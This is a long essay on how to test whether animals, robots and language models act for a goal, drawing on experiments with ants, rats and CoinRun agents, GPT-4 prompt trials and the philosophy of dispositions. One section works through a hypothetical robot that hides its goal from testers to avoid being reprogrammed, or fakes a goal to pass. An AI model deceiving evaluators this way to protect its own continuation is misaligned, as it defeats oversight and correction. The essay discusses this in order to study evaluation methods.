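This follows from his definition. If the ant takes the left path, climbs over a barrier and eats the sugar, the left path still led to sugar. But James would have drawn the opposite conclusion, since he counts Romeo as passing if Romeo scales the wall. The disagreement is about the list of actions. If "go left" covers everything that happens on the left path, climbing is part of the original action and the tester has not blocked it. If "walk along the left path" and "climb over the barrier on the left path" are separate actions, the barrier blocked the first and the ant switched to the second. Either list is acceptable if the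 tester writes it down before releasing the ant.

The reply is more worrying as a general policy. A tester who expects the ant to want sugar could say that an ant that stayed at the barrier hadn't noticed the barrier, and that an ant that wandered off was put off by the barrier's smell. If the tester can blame the obstacle for any unwelcome result, no result can count against the hypothesis. Hausman's answer to vague ceteris paribus clauses also applies here. An excuse is legitimate if it names what interfered and other people can check it.

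The check has to be independent of the ant under test. Before the experiment, the tester can put other hungry ants on the left path, beyond the point where they could choose the right path, and count how many reach the sugar. If none of 30 does, we can be 95% confident that the barrier lets through less than about 10% of such ants. The tester should also check that the right path works as well as before, and watch whether the ant under test touches the barrier. Psychologists call this sort of precaution a manipulation check.

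The obstacle doesn't have to be perfect. When an experimenter chose the path, the left path led to sugar with probability 0.60 and the right path with probability 0.40. Suppose a barrier on the left stops some of the ants that would otherwise have arrived, and that climbing has no downside for them.

| Share that the barrier lets through | Chance of sugar on the left | Better path for sugar |
| --- | --- | --- |
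| None | 0 | Right |
| Half | 0.30 | Right |
| Four in five | 0.48 | Left |

An ant that wants sugar should change paths if the barrier lets through less than two thirds, and climb if it lets through four in five. The tester can therefore predict the ant's choice from the measured share, and an ant that climbs over a low barrier is evidence for the hypothesis rather than a failed experiment. This is a better response than Gietelink Oldenziel's because it doesn't discard the result.

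The check counts ants that reach the sugar, so ants that don't want sugar would make the barrier seem harder to cross than it is. Starving the ants first helps, but the tester is then assuming that starved ants want sugar. Using a gap too narrow for an ant's body avoids this assumption, because the tester can compare the widths of the gap and the ant without knowing what the ant wants.

### Cost, novelty and information

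Even an obstacle that blocks a path completely changes more than whether the path leads to the goal. A barrier with a strong smell, for instance, would affect the ant's choice directly, which violates Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention.

Extra effort is the easiest of these side effects to overlook. Suppose sugar is worth 10 to an ant, so that the right path is worth 0.40 × 10 = 4. If the ant has already walked most of the way to a barrier on the left, the effort of going back and round might outweigh 5 units of that value. Staying put is then the better choice, even though the ant wants the sugar and knows another way to it. Moving the barrier to the fork, where both paths start, would remove the extra walk. But it would also block the shade, so an ant that was going left for the shade might then go right, like the robot that lost its view when a barrier closed the bridge. In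 that case the tester could put the barrier just beyond the shady stretch and bring the right path's entrance close to it.

The novelty of a barrier can bias the result in either direction. A cautious animal may retreat from a strange object, which looks like giving up, and a curious one may explore it, which looks like persistence. One control is a sham barrier made of the same material, with an opening wide enough to walk through. If ants leave the left path when the barrier is a sham, they are avoiding the object, since the path still leads to sugar.

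The information an obstacle carries is harder to remove. A fallen branch across one path may be a sign of a storm that has also blocked the other, just as a failed bridge suggested a flood to the robot. The tester can toss a coin each morning to decide which path to block, leaving the other open, so that a barrier on the left is no longer evidence that the right is blocked too. But the ants can't know about the coin. They could learn over many mornings that one path is always open, but by then the barriers would no longer be new to them.

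By then, though, the ants might also have learned to turn right whenever they met a barrier on the left. An ant with that habit would pass every test in which the right path led to sugar, but it might also turn right when it was full or when there was no sugar at the end.

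## Does changing the value of a goal or the effect of an action show more than an obstacle?

To detect an ant that has merely learned to turn right at every barrier, an experimenter can leave both paths open and change how much the ant values sugar, for example by feeding it sugar until it is full. Or she can keep the sugar as attractive as before but supply it whichever way the ant goes. Psychologists have done both with rats, using a lever instead of a path.

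### Spoiling the food

Hungry rats soon learn to press a lever for food pellets. They may be pressing in order to get the pellets. But a rat may also press simply because it is in the box where pressing used to pay. Adams and Dickinson developed an experiment in 1981 that distinguishes these explanations. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, it typically goes as follows:

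1. Train hungry rats to press the lever for pellets.
2. Make the pellets unattractive in the home cage, away from the lever, by letting the rats eat a large number of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea.
3. Return the rats to the lever and count how often they press, without delivering any pellets.

Psychologists call lowering the value of a goal *outcome devaluation*. After food pellets lose their value, a rat should immediately press a lever for them less often only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and can judge pellets by what it now wants.

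The experimenter withholds the pellets in the final step so that the rats can't learn from eating them. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat that pressed out of habit would get one, find it disgusting and learn to stop. It would then behave just like a rat that had foreseen the result. Rats also press less when pressing no longer produces food, so the experimenter compares their pressing for the spoiled food with their pressing for a food that is still attractive, and withholds both.

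Rats press less for the spoiled food after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing even though they no longer want it. Psychologists define a habit by this failure to respond to the food's loss of value. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed early in training and a habit later.

Because the pellets are devalued away from the lever, the lever looks and smells the same as before and the rat gets no hint about other routes to food. An obstacle can't hold these conditions fixed. But devaluation changes only the goal, and the action could still reach it, so this doesn't produce the counterfactual in the blocking test. The experimenter learns that pressing depends on what pellets are worth to the rat, but not what the rat would do if pressing stopped working.

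### Pellets for nothing

*Contingency degradation* keeps the food attractive and weakens its link with the action. The experimenter delivers pellets whether or not the rat presses. Psychologists measure the link by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.6 and pellets never arrive otherwise, so ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter adds free pellets until the chance of a pellet without a press is also 0.6, ΔP falls to 0. A rat that was pressing for pellets then no longer has a reason to press.

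Degradation is close to the guarantee test, which raises both probabilities to 1. It is easier to arrange because the pellet only has to be equally likely with or without a press, not certain. But it has the same weakness, since a rat that finds pressing effortless may carry on, like the indifferent ant. The rat also has to learn from experience that pellets now come anyway, so the experimenter can't exclude new learning from the test. A rat that keeps pressing may be doing so out of habit, or it may not have noticed the change.

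The two experiments measure somewhat different abilities. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures became insensitive to degradation but still responded to devaluation. An animal can apparently track an outcome's value without tracking whether its actions still produce it.

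### People are harder to overtrain

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people, like rats, form habits through practice. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, for one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group was less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack.

In five experiments between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through extra practice, using electric shocks, loud noises and rewards, but failed every time. In one experiment, which closely followed Tricomi's procedure, 64 people in New York worked for M&Ms and corn chips. The table gives the change in presses per second between the end of training and the test.

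| Training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack still wanted | Change for the snack they were full of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| Three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |

If practice had produced a habit, the gap in pressing rate between the snacks would have been narrower after three days than after one. It was 0.84 presses per second after three days and 0.66 after one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

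Molinero and colleagues tried degradation instead, and improved it by making pressing counterproductive. During training, a press brought coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing brought none. In the test, a press still brought coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing raised the probability to 0.9. ΔP was therefore −0.3, which removed the problem of indifference by giving anyone who wanted coins a reason to stop. Each participant practised one response four times as much as another. The table gives the share of seconds in which participants pressed.

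| Participants | Less practised response, training → test | More practised response, training → test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.88 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.38 |
| 57 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.62 |
| 147 | 0.91 → 0.38 | 0.91 → 0.40 |

People pressed much less once pressing reduced their winnings, and the extra practice did not change this. Those who kept pressing tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. They were still trying to get coins but had a false belief about how, like the robot with a wrong map, so it would be a mistake to count their presses as habits.

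Devaluation can mislead in a similar way. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits. For example, someone who isn't full keeps pressing because they still want the snack. Experimenters should therefore measure how much people want the snack before interpreting what they do, as de Wit and colleagues did.

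People may also form habits and then override them. Molinero and colleagues describe experiments in which old responses interfered with new ones when people had about half a second or less to prepare, but not when they had longer. If people do override habits in this way, passing the test shows that the goal controlled their behaviour when they had time to think, and they might still fail in a hurry.

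### Moving the cheese

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

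To make this precise, they give each ordinary variable in a causal model a *mechanism variable*, whose value is the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their smallest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, *D*. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, *X*, matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility, *U*, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mechanism variable for *X* is *p*, for *U* it is *q*, and for *D* it is the mouse's policy.

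If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing *p* or *q* can reverse its best choice:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The procedure uses such changes to work out which variable is the decision and which is the goal:

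1. Change *q* and keep *p* the same. The mouse's policy changes, so it depends on where the cheese is.
2. Change *p* and keep *q* the same. The policy changes again, so it also depends on how the mouse slides.
3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by giving it cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Then change *p*. The policy stays the same, so the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
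4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, for example by sliding it to a random side. Then change *q*. The policy stays the same, so the mouse was responding to *q* only because its choice had effects.

The conclusion of the procedure is that *D* is a decision and that the mouse makes it for the sake of *U*. Steps 3 and 4 cut a link, as contingency degradation does. Steps 1 and 2 do more than an obstacle does, because they can reverse which action is better while leaving both available.

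Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose a best policy, don't switch between equally good policies without a reason, and can respond to every change the experimenter makes.

The mouse can't observe *p* and *q* directly, so it may need many trials to learn about a change. The experimenter therefore keeps the change in place and records the policy once the mouse's behavior is stable. This allows the kind of learning that Adams and Dickinson prevented. A mouse that repeated whatever last brought it cheese could adapt to every row of the table without foreseeing anything. To find out whether the mouse anticipates the effect of its choice, an experimenter could let it watch someone move the cheese and then record only its first choice.

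The result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the experimenter leaves out *U*, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. When a human and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure also wrongly attributes all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues point out both limitations and accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

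### How long does the system have to adapt?

If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room gets too cold and make the room colder. The thermostat passed Powers's test, but it doesn't adapt when its action has a different effect, so it isn't an agent on this definition. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is therefore an agent.

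They treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, in much the same way. After training, the system generally applies a fixed policy, so it can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the altered world would produce a different policy, so the agent is the training process. This conclusion wouldn't apply to a system that can still learn from recent events after training, as Ward and colleagues argue language models can.

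An evolved reflex fits the same pattern. If wiping its knee spread the acid instead of removing it, the headless frog would presumably go on wiping. But if wiping spread the acid for all frogs over many generations, natural selection could favour frogs with a different reflex.

These verdicts depend on how much time and how much of the surroundings a tester includes:

| System | Adapts without further practice | Adapts after many trials | Adapts if we include what produced it |
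| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rat after moderate training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rat after extensive training | No | Probably | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Frog's reflex | No | No | Possibly, through natural selection |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | No | No | Yes, through retraining |
| Rock that fell into a pipe | No | No | No |

Including the creation process explains why the thermostat is well suited to heating a room. It helps less with finding out what the thermostat itself intends, because the answer may concern only its designers. If a plumber chose the rock, the rock and the plumber together would be an agent too. A tester therefore has to say in advance where the system ends and how long the system has to adapt.

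### Inferring intention without knowing the utilities

Ward and colleagues use the same idea to define intention from behaviour alone. Under their subjective definition, the test is whether some alternative would become at least as good as the chosen policy, given the agent's own beliefs and utilities, if certain outcomes were fixed. Their behavioural definition replaces this comparison with whether the agent actually changes its policy when those outcomes are fixed.

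Let Γ(*M*) be the policy that a system adopts in the world described by the causal model *M*. Suppose this policy is π. The system behaviourally intends the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if there is a minimal set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a minimal collection *W* of settings for each variable in *Y*, with *e* among the settings for *O*, such that

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*, with *Y* as under π in the settings *W*).

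We can apply this without knowing what the system wants, but we do need to observe the system in both worlds. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises its expected utility after every possible intervention, and it must choose π over an alternative only if π is strictly better.

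The example of Alice and her plants illustrates the proof. Suppose the plants' growth is worth 10 to her and the act of watering is worth −1. Watering is then worth 9 in total, and not watering is worth 0. If the plants would grow without being watered, not watering is worth 10.

Suppose Alice stops watering the plants when we fix their growth to what it would have been if she had watered them. Watering is still worth 9, because it leads to the same growth as before. If Alice is optimal, she stops only if not watering is now worth at least 9, which is the condition for subjective intention.

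Conversely, suppose that not watering becomes at least as good as watering when growth is fixed. If it becomes better, an optimal Alice stops. If watering has no downside for her, both options are worth 10, and she stops because of the second condition, which rules out the indifferent ant.

The theorem doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because robust optimality is an assumption about how the system chooses, given what it wants. The assumption is also very strong, because it requires the system to respond correctly to changes it has never encountered. An animal that needs a hundred trials to notice free food doesn't qualify. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of adaptive systems, and that the definition fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

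### Two agents in CoinRun

They apply the definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the player starts at the left end of each level and the coin is always at the right end. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues reported that an AI agent trained on this version had learned to run to the right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it but was still good at getting through the level. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was.

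The standard agent carried on to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent with more varied training changed course when the coin was in front of it, and they conclude that it did intend to get it.

Putting the coin in front of the agent guarantees only one outcome, which wasn't enough in the case of Louis's two victims. Even if the standard agent wanted both the coin and the end of the level, it would have kept running. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, and that the result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. The agent's failure to collect coins in other places is better evidence, because an agent that wanted both would have collected the coin on its way, unless the coin wasn't worth the detour.

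Whether an agent changed its policy also depends on what counts as a policy. If neither agent was still learning when the researchers moved the coin, each had a fixed rule for turning what it saw into moves, and Kenton and colleagues would say that neither was an agent after training. Ward and colleagues describe policies more coarsely, as plans such as "go to the end of the level", and the agent with varied training did change its plan. The two groups disagree about where to draw the line between a policy and the actions it produces. Either way, the experiment showed that the coin's position guided one system and not the other, which nobody could have discovered from levels where the coin was always at the end.

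### How well does a goal explain what a system does?

In 2018 Orseau and colleagues proposed scoring a system's behaviour, instead of giving a verdict on it, by comparing two explanations. One treats the system as an agent that optimises something, and the other treats it as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The comparison doesn't require changing the system's surroundings. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts say the method has clear experimental support and can handle an agent that occasionally changes its goal.

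Kenton and colleagues interpret this method as measuring how much a goal can compress a description of the behaviour. For example, "takes the shortest route to the cheese" may replace a long list of turns. They object that this can't work for the mouse on the ice, because its single choice takes one bit to record and no description using a goal could be shorter. They also object that a method based only on what a system does could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. That seems less worrying, because the rock can be described very briefly as a device that stays where it is.

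The predictive score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, is lowest for random behaviour and highest when the system always makes the uniquely best choice. To see how such a score might work, suppose that a mouse heads for the cheese at a share *s* of two-way junctions, where *s* is at least one half. Compared with guessing by tossing a coin, a prediction that allows for the right number of mistakes gains

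1 + *s* log₂ *s* + (1 − *s*) log₂ (1 − *s*)

bits per junction. This is 0 if the mouse chooses at random, about 0.28 if it heads for the cheese four times in five, and 1 if it always does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of this kind is objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it can't be distinguished from one wandering. If the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, its moves provide no evidence of whether it wants to. They also ask exactly what the goal is, since a mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want it now or later. They think methods for reading goals from a system's internal states have the same problem.

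Adding a second mouse makes behavior harder to interpret. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be trying to mislead its rival. Its best move now depends on what the rival expects, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

Some of these problems come from missing evidence, and an experimenter can gather more by putting cheese in the maze, replacing one piece with another, or delaying access to the cheese. But no finite series of changes will distinguish every possible version of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score measures the fit between a model and a system. Still, two people who agree on the model will calculate the same score, so the score isn't arbitrary.

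A mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell also scores lower on MacDermott's measure. Everitt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by first testing what an agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. Suppose a robot takes the right corridor 60% of the time. It looks poorly motivated next to a perfect robot, but not if separate trials show that it can read the signs correctly only 62% of the time. Testing each robot's abilities is better than making the same allowance for mistakes with every robot. But the method depends on the robot trying its best in the separate trials, because if it held back, it would seem incapable rather than unwilling.

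*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the gap between ability and results. It notes that the best poker player can still lose through bad luck, and argues that assessing agency requires understanding what a system could do under other conditions, as well as observing its behaviour.

### Watching without interfering

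Pandžić and colleagues go in the opposite direction. They propose measuring how intentional an action is from observations of a system and its surroundings, without interventions or assumptions about its goal. Drawing on neuroscience, they suggest five features of intentional action and a way to measure each using information theory:

| Feature | What they measure | Expected for intentional action |
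| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given current events | High |
| Control | Whether the system acts as it does despite events that made the action less likely | Several such events |
| Memory | How much past actions reveal about the next one | High |
| Independence from single events ("endogeny") | How much any one event reveals about the next action, given the previous action | Close to none |
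| Complexity | How much events reveal together that they don't reveal separately | High |

Someone who sees a $20 bill on the way to work and walks past it shows control. If *e* is the sight of the money and α is walking on, the relevant quantity is

log₂ [P(α | *e*) / P(α)],

which is negative when *e* makes α less likely. Complexity is easiest to see in an ant that goes left when exactly one of two scents is present. If each scent is present half the time, independently of the other, neither tells an observer which way the ant will go, but together they settle it.

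Pandžić and colleagues stress that no single feature is enough. They haven't tested the measures yet, but they expect random and purely reactive systems to score lower on most of them than systems that plan. Two simple cases suggest that even a combination of the features may be misleading.

A pendulum swings left and right in a room where nothing affects it. An observer who starts watching at a random moment can't tell from the surroundings which way it will swing next, so conflict is high. The observer can tell from its last swing, so memory is also high, and no single event predicts its movement. The pendulum therefore has three of the five features. Now suppose that alarms ring at random in a building and a woman leaves when, and only when, she hears one. Her action has none of the five features, because the alarm alone predicts it perfectly. Yet she leaves to escape a fire, and would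 stay if leaving were more dangerous.

Richer data about how the woman finds her way out might raise her score, but the measures also limit each other. If a system has two possible actions and depends only on current events, its conflict and complexity can't add up to more than one bit, because the more those events determine the action, the less uncertain the action is.

The larger problem with relying on observation is that an ant that goes left for sugar and an ant that goes left for shade can produce identical records, and so identical scores. The method that Pandžić and colleagues propose therefore can't replace a test of what an agent intends, though this doesn't refute their proposal, because they don't try to identify the content of a goal. They criticise Kenton and colleagues for a result that depends on which variables the observer chooses, but admit that their own method requires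 someone to separate the system from its environment first.

Observation does have one advantage over spoiling pellets, giving free coins or moving cheese. The system encounters nothing unusual, so it has no reason to suspect a test.

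## What if the test itself changes how the system behaves?

Blocked corridors, spoiled food and moved cheese are unusual, so a subject may notice them and guess that someone is testing it. In his original post, Gietelink Oldenziel asks what happens if the robot knows about the test and tries to deceive the tester, and he answers, "Yes, this breaks the model."

The test is easy to mislead. Suppose a full battery is worth 10 to the charging robot. Corridor *a*₁ leads to one with probability 0.9, so it is worth 9, and *a*₂, with probability 0.6, is worth 6. The robot knows that the tester will reprogramme it if it takes *a*₁, which it counts as a loss of 20. It therefore takes *a*₂, and the Intentional Agency Experiment stops with the verdict that it doesn't want a full battery. The robot gave up only 3 units to get this verdict, because it wants to go on charging. Pretending to have a goal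 is just as easy. A robot that doesn't care about its battery can pass every round if it knows which corridors are best and expects a reward for passing.

A test can mislead even when the subject is honest, because it can change the goal it is meant to detect. Philosophers have studied the general problem using examples such as wires and glasses, where deception plays no part.

### Live only when touched

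A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it *would* respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Tests of intention have the same form, since they define an ant's goal by what the ant would do if a path stopped leading to that goal.

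The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a machine, which he called an electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. In a passage quoted in Hájek's *Minkish dispositions*, the machine detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct electricity if something touched it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the untouched wire is live. On a "reverse cycle", the machine makes a live wire go dead at the first touch. Testing either wire by touching it would give the wrong answer.

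Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. The encyclopedia also describes masks, which leave a disposition in place but stop it from showing, and mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. Lewis's example of a mimic is the Hater of Styrofoam, who hears the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck and comes to tear the dish apart. The last column of the table adds a similar problem for someone testing a robot.

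| Case | Before the test | During the test | Similar problem with a robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electro-fink | The wire is dead | It conducts | The robot has no interest in charging until the tester's questions give it one |
| Reverse-cycle fink | The wire is live | It doesn't conduct | The robot wants to charge, but gives up the goal on hearing that *a*₁ will fail |
| Mask: packing material round a glass | The glass is fragile | It doesn't break | The robot wants to charge, but hides this |
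| Mimic: the Hater of Styrofoam | The dish isn't fragile | It breaks | The robot takes *a*₂ because it thinks the tester is hinting at it |

If the robot is only hiding its goal, the tester might reveal the goal by withdrawing the threat to reprogramme the robot. This won't work if the announcement has made the robot give up the goal, because the robot no longer has it.

Someone might defend the simple analysis by asking how a disposition could vanish before the response occurs. If it takes a moment to vanish, the response should come first, and if it vanishes instantly, the case seems fantastical. Lewis replied that responses also take time. A current has to flow for a while to electrocute someone, and an ordinary circuit-breaker can cut it off before it does.

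A thing might also detect the stimulus before it arrives. Lewis thought a defender of the simple analysis could answer this by refusing to backtrack from the blow to its warning signs. That works for an imagined blow, but an experimenter has to make real preparations, and the subject may notice them.

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the mistake in these cases. Someone commits the conditional fallacy when they define a statement by what would happen under some condition, but overlook that the condition itself could change whether the statement is true. For example, suppose we define "awake" as "would answer if asked whether they were awake". The question would wake a light sleeper, and she would answer, so the definition counts her as awake even while she is asleep and no one has asked.

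### Keeping the goal in place

Lewis repaired the analysis by specifying what has to survive the test. A fragile glass has some property, such as the way its molecules are bonded, that joins with a blow to cause breaking. He calls this the causal basis of its fragility. Leaving out one refinement, his proposal is that *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if

*x* has an intrinsic property *B* such that, if *x* underwent *s* and kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *r*.

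Suppose a sorcerer will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass if anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, because it would lose *B*, the property that lets it break. But it would break if struck while keeping *B*, so it counts as fragile. Both counterfactuals are true, though the second describes a more far-fetched situation.

*B* must be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself, which excludes cases like Willie's. Willie is a weak pacifist, but his very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who picks on Willie will get hurt, but the dangerous disposition is his brother's. *B* must also help to cause the response, which excludes irrelevant properties such as the colour of the glass. The refinement left out above is that *B* must include everything about the glass itself that contributes to the breaking. Otherwise a glass that had only half of what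 it needs to be fragile, and would gain the other half when struck, would count as fragile before it was struck.

Martin warned that adding "ceteris paribus" can't repair the simple analysis. If asked which other things must stay equal, we will want to say the glass's dispositions, which makes the definition circular. Lewis considered holding the glass's whole intrinsic character fixed instead. This avoids the circularity but holds too much fixed, because a glass that doesn't bend, compress or vibrate when something hits it doesn't break either.

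Under this repair, the robot intends to charge if it has some internal state *B* such that, if it heard that *a*₁ would fail and kept *B*, the news and *B* would together cause it to take *a*₂. We can't just require the robot to keep its *goals*, because a goal is what we are trying to define. We also can't hold everything inside the robot fixed, because then it couldn't hear the news. The tester has to look inside the robot and find the part that holds the goal. No one can come close to doing this reliably for an ant or a person.

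The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the repair also doesn't handle masks. A glass in packing material keeps its molecular bonds when struck but still doesn't break. Lewis preferred to handle such cases by describing the stimulus more fully. A poison, for example, is a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen treat finks in the same way. On their view, a live wire with a reverse-cycle fink attached isn't disposed to conduct when touched, only to conduct when touched in the absence of the fink, so the simple analysis is correct. Lewis would object that two identical wires must have the same dispositions, whatever is attached to them, but his own treatment of the packed glass seems to conflict with this. Most philosophers have nonetheless given up the simple analysis, according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions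 revisited and revised*.

A tester can leave that dispute unresolved. On either view, the tester must be able to say that the robot would take *a*₂ if there were no threats, rewards, hints or suspicion. That condition is an exclusive ceteris paribus clause, and it is as hard to complete as any other.

### A man who could not have done otherwise

Interference can mislead a tester even if it never happens. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined a man named Black who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he waits to see what Jones is about to decide. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use threats, hypnosis or tampering with Jones's brain to make him perform it. Jones decides on the action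 for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

Frankfurt was arguing against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

The example is equally a problem for counterfactual tests of intention. Frankfurt doesn't specify the action, so suppose Jones sells his house to pay off a debt. We check whether he would still have sold it if the sale would not have paid off the debt.

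| Would the sale pay off the debt? | What Jones is inclined to do | What Black does | Does Jones sell? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Sell | Nothing | Yes |
| No | Keep the house | Intervenes | Yes |
| No | Keep the house | Nothing, because we hold him back | No |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that the debt had nothing to do with the sale. The correct comparison is between the first row and the last, where we hold Black's behaviour fixed as it actually was. Frankfurt's reason for fixing it is that everything happened just as it would have without Black. But an observer who doesn't know about Black has no reason to hold his behaviour fixed.

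Some philosophers object that Jones does have an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that Black was waiting for. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Frankfurt answers that this "flicker" of freedom is at most a precursor of a decision, so it can't be what makes Jones responsible. The sign is much more useful to a tester, because someone who watched Jones's face as well as the sale would see that the debt mattered to him.

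Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that Black's mechanism is incoherent because nothing could cause a person to perform an *action* he can't avoid. If she is right, whatever Black produced in the second row would not be Jones's action. This could save the principle about responsibility, but an observer who records only whether the house changes hands would still be misled.

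Before introducing Black, Frankfurt described three other men named Jones, whose cases pose a harder problem. Each has decided for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones₁ always does what he has decided to do, whatever the consequences. Jones₂ panics, forgets his decision and obeys the threat. Jones₃ takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his earlier decision.

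| | Would he have done it without the threat? | Would he have done it without his own decision? | What moved him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones₁ | Yes | No | His decision |
| Jones₂ | Yes | Yes | The threat |
| Jones₃ | Yes | Yes | His decision |

Jones₂ and Jones₃ have the same answers in both columns, and neither would have acted without both the threat and the decision. No combination of these changes can distinguish them, although they acted from different motives. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to know what happened in a case like Jones₃'s. We would need evidence about the process that led to his action, such as signs of panic.

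### GPT-4 and the ambulance

The same problems arise with language models, which are AI systems that reply to text with more text. An experimenter can easily change a single sentence of the prompt (the text that the model receives) and see whether the reply changes. It is harder to keep the model's goal fixed, because the goal often comes partly from the prompt. The goal is therefore not the kind of intrinsic property that Lewis had in mind, and editing the prompt may change it.

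Ward and colleagues tested their behavioural definition of intention on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They gave it a prompt, then added words that fixed an outcome. If the meaning of the reply changed, they counted this as evidence that the model had intended that outcome. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the trials are still useful as examples of method.

In one trial, a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 replied that they should call emergency services and not try to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin if the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

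The extra sentence guaranteed that help was coming, but it also left the aspirin as the only open question and showed that the user was taking the symptoms seriously. GPT-4 may have intended to get help for the user, or it may have been answering whichever question seemed most urgent or producing the kind of reply that usually follows such a message. A sentence like "My sister is already on the way" would have been a useful control, as a sham barrier would be in an experiment on an ant.

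Another trial did have a control. The experimenters instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question included "banana", GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice, without hinting. When the question included "apple" instead, it kept hinting. The last two questions differ by one word, so neither the length of the message nor the mention of a fruit explains why GPT-4 stopped hinting after "banana".

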